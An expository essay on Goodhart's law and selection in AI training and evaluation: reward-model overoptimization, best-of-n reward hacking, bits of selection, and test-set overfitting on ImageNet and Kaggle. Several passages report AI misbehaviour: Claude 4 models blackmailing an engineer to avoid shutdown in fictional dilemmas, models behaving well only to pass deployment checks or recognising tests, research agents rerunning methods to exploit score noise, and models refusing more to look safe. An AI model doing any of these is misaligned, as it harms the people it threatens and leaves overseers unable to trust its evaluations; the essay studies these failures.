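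The result can be different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. In a normal distribution, which has light tails, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. Extreme values of quality or error are so much rarer than fairly high ones that an extreme total usually combines a fairly high value of each. With heavy tails, an extreme total usually comes from one huge value, which is nearly always an error if errors have much heavier tails than quality.

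For example, suppose one training run in 1,000 has a glitch that adds a random amount to its score, far more than any difference in quality. True quality is normally distributed and unrelated to the glitch. If any run has the glitch, a glitched run gets selected, and its expected quality is only average.

| Candidates | Bits | Chance that a glitched run wins | Winner's average quality (in σ) | Without glitches (in σ) |
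|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 6% | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 3.85 |

Six bits of selection work almost as well as they would without glitches, while 13 bits give no benefit. The glitch rate was the same for every sweep size, but a small sweep seldom contains a glitch.

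*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes. It considers keeping only candidates that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the average quality of the kept candidates returns to its level before selection, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent of quality and have tails lighter than any exponential, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

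Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for training. Developers often penalise the KL divergence between a model and the version they started from, to limit how far training changes it. Kwa and colleagues proved that when rewards have heavy tails, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence close to zero. It only has to produce an answer with an enormous reward occasionally, and if those rewards are errors, its answers may be no better than before. This can't happen when selecting the best of *n*, because of the limit on rare traits.

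### Why quality can fall even with light tails

The best-known experiment on this problem found that true quality falls under strong selection. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which is a language model trained to score answers. They had this model label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of *n* and checked how the large model scored it.

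The large model's score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

true score = *d* · (α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for each small model. The peak comes at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger small models had a lower β, so their scores held up better under strong selection.

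For reinforcement learning, the last term was β·ln *d* instead of β*d*. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted the true score against the small model's score, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

That similarity is evidence against a sharp distinction between selecting and training. With these reward models, the damage depended mostly on how high the proxy score rose. But selection reached such high scores only because generating answers takes little compute. No developer can choose among 60,000 full-size models, whereas gradient updates can push one model's score very high.

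Heavy tails don't seem to explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues measured how two open reward models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and how one of them scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the best input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. OpenAI's reward models may have been different, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors depend on quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers, which works for ordinary answers but fails for extremely long ones.

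Kwa and colleagues constructed a case in which scores are right on average and have light tails, but only candidates within one standard deviation of average quality get noisy scores. These candidates' errors have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 could come from a candidate ten standard deviations above average, but it is far more likely to come from a slightly above-average candidate with an error of about 9. However high the developer sets the threshold, the typical winner is at most one standard deviation above average.

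Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where quality and error are both normal but related. If *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, then for a high threshold *m* on the score, measured from the average:

average quality above the threshold ≈ *m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

They assumed that quality varies more than error, which guarantees that the result is positive and stronger selection helps. Without that assumption, the result can be negative. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

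If errors are independent of quality, selection may fail to improve quality but can't reduce it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call it a weak Goodhart's law when optimisation is useless and a strong one when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong law in which the worst candidates have the largest errors and those errors are heavy-tailed. In one version, doubling a high threshold cuts average quality to a quarter, and quality approaches its minimum as the threshold rises.

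### Finding the turning point

Later work has looked for the point at which more selection stops helping. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it the hacking threshold. If *q*(*u*) is the average true quality of candidates whose score has rank *u*, the winner's average quality is the integral

∫ *q*(*u*) · *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) d*u*, from 0 to 1

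As *n* grows, more weight falls on the top ranks, so the result depends more on the true quality of the highest scorers. Khalaf and colleagues state that the winner's quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or turns exactly once. This is true if *q* rises to a single peak and then falls, but a less regular *q* can produce several turns. For example, if only candidates near the middle and just below the top were good, the winner's quality would rise and fall twice.

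A developer who can measure true quality for some candidates can estimate the threshold and stop there. Another option is soft selection, which picks at random but gives higher scorers a better chance, so one inflated score is less likely to decide the result.

The threshold also depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and *M* comparisons between pairs of answers are the only evidence about it. The average gain in true quality is then at most

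σ · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence in nats and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar one for any selection. The second holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the developer is in effect picking the best of those 2*M*. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore supports at most one more bit of useful selection.

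They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The best true score each reward model could achieve grew with √(ln *M*), as predicted. For the smallest reward models, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and one proportional to ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports very slow growth but not the exact formula.

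The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these methods well.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a score that covers safety. They had a simulated robot's control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The researchers ran 60 tasks with an accurate simulator and with three faulty ones.

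| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None, one proposal | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Selection with a faulty simulator still helped on average, but it lost most of its safety benefit, and in some groups of tasks it eventually did harm. In one group involving human safety, going from 30 proposals to 75 reduced safe completions from 41 of 50 runs (82%) to 35 (70%). That drop could be chance, and Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect.

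Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They took the saved proposals from runs with one of the faulty simulators and considered only those that it predicted to be safe. Picking the one with the most progress from the first 5 proposals led to 95 unsafe choices, and picking from all 75 led to 161. The larger search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. No rule based on the simulator's predictions could have removed them. Soft selection helped somewhat, raising safe completions from 47.8% to 52.2% with one faulty simulator.

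### What the final check selects for

A model's motives can also cause error in a test. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training strengthens whatever motives lead to highly rewarded behaviour. They describe three kinds of model. The first wants reward for its own sake. The second behaves well in order to be deployed, usually to serve an unrelated long-term goal. The third has a patchwork of narrow habits, such as making code pass its tests and pleasing the grader, which together earn a high reward.

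When the reward is flawed, all three can do better in training than a model with the motives its developers intended. If a coding task comes with a faulty test, for instance, the model gets more reward by satisfying the test than by writing correct code. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions gave too little attention to the next step, when developers check the trained model and decide whether to use it. A check that training never rewarded can reverse the advantage. For example, offering a high reward for doing something harmful exposes a model that wants reward, but a model that wants to be deployed will refuse.

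To calculate the effect of such a check on a made-up set of candidates, suppose it catches nine in ten of the reward-seeking models and none of the others.

| What the model wants | Share before the check | Share that passes | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers intended | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| Reward | 60% | 10% | 13% |
| To be deployed | 10% | 100% | 22% |

The check lets through 46% of models, which is 1.1 bits of selection. It makes models with the intended motives 2.2 times as likely, and does the same for models whose only goal is deployment. If it caught every reward-seeker, 75% of the models that passed would have the intended motives and 25% would have deployment as their only goal. To change the ratio between these two groups, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, perhaps from the model's internal workings.

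Nobody knows the real starting shares, and Mallen and Shlegeris give arguments in both directions. Many long-term goals would make a model seek deployment, so such models could be common. But pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning than pursuing it for the sake of a distant goal, and training may favour models that need less reasoning. Models that want to be deployed may also fail some checks, because they can mistake a test for a real opportunity to misbehave.

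If such models are rare, a single check can't make them common. If they were one in a million before this check, they would be at most 2.2 in a million after it. That protection weakens when developers respond to failures by changing the training. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who keep seeing bad behaviour may end up training on something very close to their own tests. The model could then learn to behave well only in tests, or to recognise when it is in one, which they think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gradient updates could therefore make a motive common even if selection alone would almost never have found it.

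## What changes when developers redesign the recipe?

When a model fails a test, the developer can discard it and train another from the same recipe, or find out why it failed and change the data, the objective or the method. Discarding failures is selection, and the number of candidates limits its effect. Changing the recipe changes the distribution that candidates are drawn from, so the number of runs no longer limits how far the result can differ from what the original recipe would typically produce.

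### Ten variants or ten rewrites

Suppose a customer service model invents refund rules in 30% of the conversations that the company's manual doesn't cover. A developer trains ten variants with different seeds and learning rates. If the variants' rates are normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the ten will invent rules in about 27% of these conversations. Choosing it exerts 3.3 bits of selection. With a thousand variants, the best one's rate would still be about 23.5%.

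A second developer reads some of the failed conversations and notices that every example in the training data gives a confident answer. The developer adds a few hundred examples in which someone admits to not knowing, trains a new model, reads its failures and rewrites the data again. After ten rounds, the failure rate is 1%.

Both developers trained ten models. A variant of the first recipe would have to be 14.5 standard deviations better than average to reach a rate of 1%. Even if the normal curve held that far out, finding one would take about 157 bits of selection, and the first recipe may not be able to produce such a model at all. Counting the second developer's ten models as candidates gives 3.3 bits. The count is arguably 0 bits, since this developer trained one model per round and never chose between models.

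After a redesign, each run has its own probability of a rare trait, so the limit *n*·*p* becomes a sum:

P(the final model has the trait) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀

This is still true but offers little protection, because knowing *p*₁ doesn't limit the others. In a single round, new data or a new reward can raise a trait's frequency from one run in a million to one run in two. OpenAI's reward from user ratings may have had such an effect on GPT-4o.

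### What the developer learns and what the developer knew

The second developer used two sources of information. They saw from the conversations that the model was bluffing, and they already knew that models imitate their training examples and that examples of admitting ignorance might therefore help.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a similar mixture in two AI agents that designed thousands of experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The agents received the scores, as any search algorithm would. They also received error messages from crashed runs and information about which ideas had grown out of which. Their pretraining supplied general knowledge, for example that features designed for video should suit this task better than features designed for still images.

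The information from the evaluations can be bounded. Imagine a third developer who has the same knowledge as the second but can't see any results. This developer flips a coin for each bit of feedback and reacts to the made-up results exactly as the second developer would react to real ones. If the feedback amounts to *k* bits in total, the coins match it with a probability of 2^(−*k*), and then both developers end up with the same model. It follows that

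P(trait, with real feedback) ≤ 2^*k* · P(trait, with coin flips)

Feedback of *k* bits can make a trait at most 2^*k* times as likely as it would be if coin flips replaced the feedback, the same maximum factor as for *k* bits of selection. Ten rounds of pass-or-fail results allow a factor of up to 1,024. The probability with coin flips reflects everything the developer knew beforehand. It can differ from the first recipe's *p* by any amount, because the developer may already know the right fix.

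The bound applies to probabilities, not to the size of the change. A four-digit safe code is only 13.3 bits, but knowing it raises the chance of opening the safe on the first try from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, and gives access to everything inside.

How much a developer learns in each round depends on what they look at. From total scores on a 1,000-question test, they learn at most 100 bits over ten rounds. Conversations contain far more information, but the developer may take only a short note from them. At about 1 bit per character of English, a 60-character note holds 60 bits, and ten such notes hold 600. The corresponding factor of 2^600 is too large to be a useful limit on rare traits. But 600 bits still limits how much the developer can overfit a large test. The bound on the winner's curse allows an average inflation of 6.4 points with 50,000 questions, compared with 46 points with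 1,000. These limits hold only if the developer used nothing beyond the notes, including impressions nobody wrote down.

### A recipe for an expert who slept through the test

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) tried to count the bits in the recipe directly. They imagined an expert who knew everything in the field up to the creation of a test set and then fell asleep. Their measure is the number of bits of instructions this expert would need, on waking, to reproduce a result.

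The description can leave out anything the expert knew before falling asleep, because that knowledge can't contain information about the test, but it must include anything discovered later, however well known. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used in a 2012 contest, "train with momentum 0.9" needs no further explanation, since researchers already understood momentum. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, came later, and researchers may have adopted it because it scored well on that test. The description therefore has to include its formula, which Arora and Zhang drew as a graph with 12 nodes and counted as about 100 bits.

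They worked out the full description for ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Its test error was 4.49%, the share of 50,000 images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses.

| Does the expert know AlexNet? | How English counts | Description (bits) | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 bit per character | 426 | 7.39% |
| Yes | 10 bits per word | 556 | 7.89% |
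| No | 1 bit per character | 729 | 8.49% |
| No | 10 bits per word | 1,032 | 9.49% |

AlexNet won the 2012 contest, and ResNet adopted some of its procedures for preparing images, training and testing. AlexNet's developers built it on the 2010 version of the data, and their paper was due before the contest began, so its design may contain no information about the test. The figure of 10 bits per word assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, a size taken from the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals.

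The error limits come from adding up probabilities, as in the limit on rare traits. Take any one description. The expert could build the model from it before seeing the test, so the test error is unlikely to be far below the true error. There are at most 2^*k* descriptions of *k* bits, so the chance that any of them gets very lucky is at most 2^*k* times the chance for one. Arora and Zhang turn this into

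true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*k* + 17) / *N*)

where *N* is the number of test images and *p* is the limit itself, found by repeating the calculation until it settles. The extra 17 bits allow for descriptions of different lengths and make the result hold with 95% confidence. For the 426-bit description, the square root comes to 2.9 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many models researchers tried, but this formula doesn't need that number. In the adaptive worst case, a test can become useless once the number of models exceeds the number of test images. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, and researchers may have tested far more models than that on it. But the limits are still 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured error, so they rule out gross overfitting but don't show whether milder overfitting occurred.

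The 426 bits measure the length of the recipe's description, not the selection that produced it. They single out one recipe among 2^426, a number with 129 digits, and no field could have tried that many. ResNet's designers found the recipe by combining what they knew with the results of far fewer runs. Many of the bits also describe details that hardly affect accuracy, so the length overstates how exceptional the recipe is.

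The description leaves out the weights because the expert trains a new network from a new random start. Arora and Zhang require the recipe to work for most seeds, say at least half, so any benefit a developer got from picking a lucky seed would not be part of the reproducible result. The description's length also gives no information about traits other than test error. Two 500-bit recipes could differ widely in how often they produce a model that deceives people.

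### When search is enough

In the refund example, no sweep could match the redesign, but in other cases a good search sometimes does as well as a redesign. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods for improving the same small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials. Ordinary search algorithms varied 14 hyperparameters within fixed ranges, while an AI agent could rewrite the training code freely.

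The score was the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and all the methods started from about 0.991. The best ordinary algorithm reached 0.9768 on average, and the code-writing agent reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.9814 with a smaller open model. The 0.0002 gap between the ordinary algorithm and the agent with Opus is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A hybrid did better than both, at 0.9739. It changed only the 14 hyperparameters, but a language model had access to the search algorithm's internal state and could propose some of the trials. The starting recipe was already sound and the trials were very short, which probably left little for a redesign to fix.

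Li's experiments seem to favour redesign. The choice of architecture (the kinds of network components and how they fit together) explained 94% of the variation in scores, and hyperparameters within one architecture explained 6%. But that split depends on which options were tested, and some of the components for extracting features from video were much worse than others. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the headline result is 0.9245 while the analysis of progress over time includes scores above 0.98. The repair of four software bugs during the project is a clearer case of redesign. The best score jumped after each repair, and Li concludes that these repairs drove most of the project's overall improvement.

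*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, tested what happens when a search can't leave its family of recipes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents redesign the training of small open models to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, receive scores from a separate evaluator and share them with the others. The score measured what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new training closed. It combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any of them did not improve.

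For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. In two of the runs, the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning as the objective. In a third, they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of another version of itself, for example one that hasn't seen the user's opinion.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
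|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Each run tried at least 150 methods, which is over 7 bits of selection if we count each method as a candidate. The run with free choice of data tried the most methods and finished last. Adding one term to the objective then raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues did only one run of each kind, on one problem and one model, and compared the scores only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

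The study also roughly compares knowledge with and without feedback. Twenty-eight human researchers, who had each published on one of the problems, spent up to eight hours on an idea but could not test it. On all seven problems the researchers chose, the agents found a higher-scoring method, after 6.4 hours on average. Part of that lead is luck, since the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Removing either source of information seemed to hurt the agents. Without access to one another's results, they closed 17.1% of the sycophancy gap instead of 23.3%. In runs without internet access, they closed 20.7% without a review of earlier research and 29.4% with one. Repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so the experiment can't show which source matters more.

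### Whether a fix carries over

The sycophancy search scored 221 methods, and picking the best of them would be 7.8 bits of selection. The agents learned far more than that from the evaluator. It used three benchmarks of about 200 right-or-wrong questions each and a pass-or-fail check on general abilities, so scoring each method could reveal up to 24 bits, or about 5,300 bits for the whole search. With that much feedback on so few questions, the worst-case limit on inflation exceeds 100 points, which makes it uninformative. Only a test that was not used in the search can show whether the improvement is real.

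Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had generalised badly from other tasks, or whether the safety training had a gap. They settled on the third explanation. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, so a model acting on its own with software tools fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably in part from science fiction.

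The developers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the test, in which the assistant did the right thing. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Next, they generated the answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The best version of these instructions reduced the rate to 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. They list nine versions, including one with no instruction, so choosing the best exerted about 3.2 bits of selection.

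Training on cases like the test produced a low rate of bad behaviour on the test but did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training on a different dataset did carry over to other situations. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain from misbehaving. With 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on the audits. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehavior was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about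 the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models also differ in other respects.

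The agents in the August study got similar results when they had only one benchmark to improve on. A team working on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, together trained 453 models. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the other refusal tests was close to zero.

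With three to five varied benchmarks, the improvements carried over much better. For all ten problems, the method that topped the leaderboard also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used scores on that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another independent test of the chosen ones. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every problem.

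Picking the best method instead of a mid-ranked one added little. In the deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Reaching the middle of the leaderboard takes 1 bit of selection and reaching the top 1% takes 6.6, so the last 5.6 bits gained at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two problems, too few to show whether the gains level off. But the result fits a search in which better recipes produce most of the gain and the final ranking is partly noise.

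Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 of those, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. The only flagged attempt to reach the top three on its leaderboard was one of these reruns.

### Problems that drop out of sight

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that repeated fixing works only while developers can see what is wrong. He compares AI training to a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers soon stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have the same trouble as before. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting for a clean dashboard is enough. Wentworth expects that an AI developer may see warning signs,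 try to train them away without addressing the cause, and end up "training the problems to no longer be easily noticeable".

One objection is that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that the resulting disasters were limited by what people could do with 20th-century technology.

Training on test-like cases in *Teaching Claude Why* did roughly what Wentworth feared, but the advice dataset also improved the audit results, so redesign doesn't always hide problems. An evaluation that the training hadn't imitated revealed the difference.

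Suppose half of all attempted fixes remove a problem's cause and half only hide it from the main test. A developer who fixes ten problems and stops when the test no longer detects any will have about five left. If an audit catches 80% of the hidden problems and the developer starts again whenever it does, 83% of the accepted fixes will be real and about 1.7 problems will remain. But Kutasov and colleagues recommend working on a solution until it generalises to a held-out evaluation, and each round leaks some information about that evaluation into the recipe. The audit may then catch fewer than 80%, so the developer needs another one that was not used in the redesign.

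Wentworth also worries that developers won't know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm took decades to appear, so no short laboratory test would have revealed it. Chen and colleagues encountered a milder problem, which they had foreseen. When agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring version got 48.0, more than twice the best permitted score of 21.6. The evaluator rejected it because it had become less willing to help with harmless requests. The researchers had added that check because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, the worse model would have been selected for its safety score, and further rounds would have built on it.

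## How much selection does the whole field exert?

A developer who trains one model with a standard recipe exerts 0 bits of selection, but the recipe became standard by beating others. Researchers publish the methods that score well, other teams copy and modify them, and the best modified versions become the next defaults. Arora and Zhang point out that DenseNet, another image classifier, inherited procedures from AlexNet just as ResNet did. The count for a single sweep leaves out this earlier selection because its effects are already in the base distribution.

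### A million runs, once or in rounds

Researchers have used ImageNet in tens of thousands of papers. If 20,000 papers each involved 50 training runs, the total would be a million. Picking the best of a million runs in a single comparison is 20 bits of selection, and picking the best of a billion is 30. Both figures are surprisingly small, given that the highest estimate for Olmo 3's later stages was 18 bits from at most 24 full-size runs.

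However, the field works in rounds rather than making one big comparison. Each round starts from earlier winners, and the bits from successive rounds add up. The table divides the same number of runs equally among different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Bits from a million runs (at most) | Bits from a billion runs (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 166 | 266 |
| 100 | 1,329 | 2,325 |
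| 1,000 | 9,966 | 19,932 |

The number of rounds matters much more than the number of runs. Multiplying the number of runs by a thousand adds only 10 bits per round, while going from one round to ten multiplies the total by more than eight. Time limits the number of rounds, because each can start only after the results of the last are known. If a method takes a year to be published, tested and copied, ten rounds fit in a decade.

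Even weak selection can add up over many rounds. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 has some feature, and other teams are 10% more likely to copy recipes that have it. This advantage is only 0.14 bits per round. After 50 rounds, about 10% of recipes would have the feature, and after 100 rounds, 93% would.

The totals in the table are upper limits on selection, because the benefit of a lucky seed disappears when another team retrains the recipe. They also leave out what researchers gain by redesigning recipes.

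### Why nobody can state the total

Teams search automatically through huge numbers of models and then publish only the best, as Arora and Zhang describe. A paper that reports one successful method could be based on one run or a thousand, a difference of about 10 bits of selection that readers can't see. Other teams also repeat failures because they were never published.

Copying, by contrast, makes the raw number of runs overstate the selection. If 1,000 laboratories each test the same 100 ideas, they make 100,000 runs, or 16.6 bits by the raw count, but they compare only 100 ideas, or 6.6 bits. The repeated runs make the comparison more reliable without adding new candidates. Calculating the true total would require a record of which runs were different and which results influenced later work, and no such record exists.

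Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, keeps better records than most of the field and publishes data on competition submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) analyses millions of notebooks and discussion threads from Kaggle's first 15 years. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) lists one competition with 35,247 submissions. Picking the best of them exerts 15.1 bits of selection, but this count omits the models that contestants trained and never submitted.

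### What years of reuse did to image tests

The total amount of selection may be unknown, but its effect on a shared test is measurable. If a field has selected models that were lucky on particular test questions, its best models should lose their advantage on new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. Researchers had been using both collections for almost a decade. The team took the new images from the same sources as the old ones and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

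| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

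Recht and colleagues attributed the 11-point drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made them drop the most. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the order of the models hardly changed. When the researchers used only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

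How the accuracy drops compare depends somewhat on whether one counts successes or errors. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The nearly unchanged ranking is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice.

The bit counts also make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the whole drop. By Russo and Zou's bound, picking the best of a billion fixed models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images would inflate the winner's score by at most 1.4 points on average. An inflation of 11 points would require about 1,750 bits of information about the test. Arora and Zhang's longest description of ResNet-152 has 1,032 bits, which would allow an inflation of at most 8.5 points. This limit is loose and does not rule out a smaller effect.

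### Why similar models overfit less

The tests lasted so well partly because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images. Models of the same accuracy would have agreed on 62% if their errors had been independent.

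An easy draw of test images raises the scores of similar models together, as an easy draw of tasks does on SWE-bench Verified. Adding another similar model therefore gives the field less chance of finding a lucky high score than adding an unrelated model would.

The study calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the true accuracy. It assumed that the models were 75.6% accurate and that nobody used earlier scores to design later models.

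| Assumption about the models | Number testable | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No use of similarity | 257,397 | 18 |
| Each pair agrees on at least 85% of images | about 1 million | 20 |
| Some images are easy for all models, and errors on the rest are independent | about 100 million | 27 |

The last assumption is not exactly true, since models also tend to agree on hard images. The 66 models were unanimously right on 27.8% of the test images and unanimously wrong on 4.7%. According to the study, this extra agreement probably makes the real number even higher.

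Because the models are similar, a million published and unpublished classifiers amount to far fewer than a million independent candidates. Progress is still possible, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle provides a cleaner test than a rebuilt dataset because it sets aside part of the original one. It usually splits the test data at random into public and private parts. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores stay hidden until the end, when they decide the winner. If contestants have overfitted the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

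Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but five, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. The five exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the data properly.

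Selection affects the best submissions most. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports that in a competition run by the insurer Allstate, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples, public scores among the top 10% of submissions were about 1 point too high. Picking the best of that many fixed, equally good candidates could inflate the winner's score by up to 0.9 points, so one round of selection could produce about the effect observed. In the worst case, that many submissions, each adapted to earlier public scores, could have made the public test nearly useless. In a speech recognition competition with almost as many submissions, the top entries did about 1 point better on the private test than on the public one.

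A stricter statistical check found more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. But with tens of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

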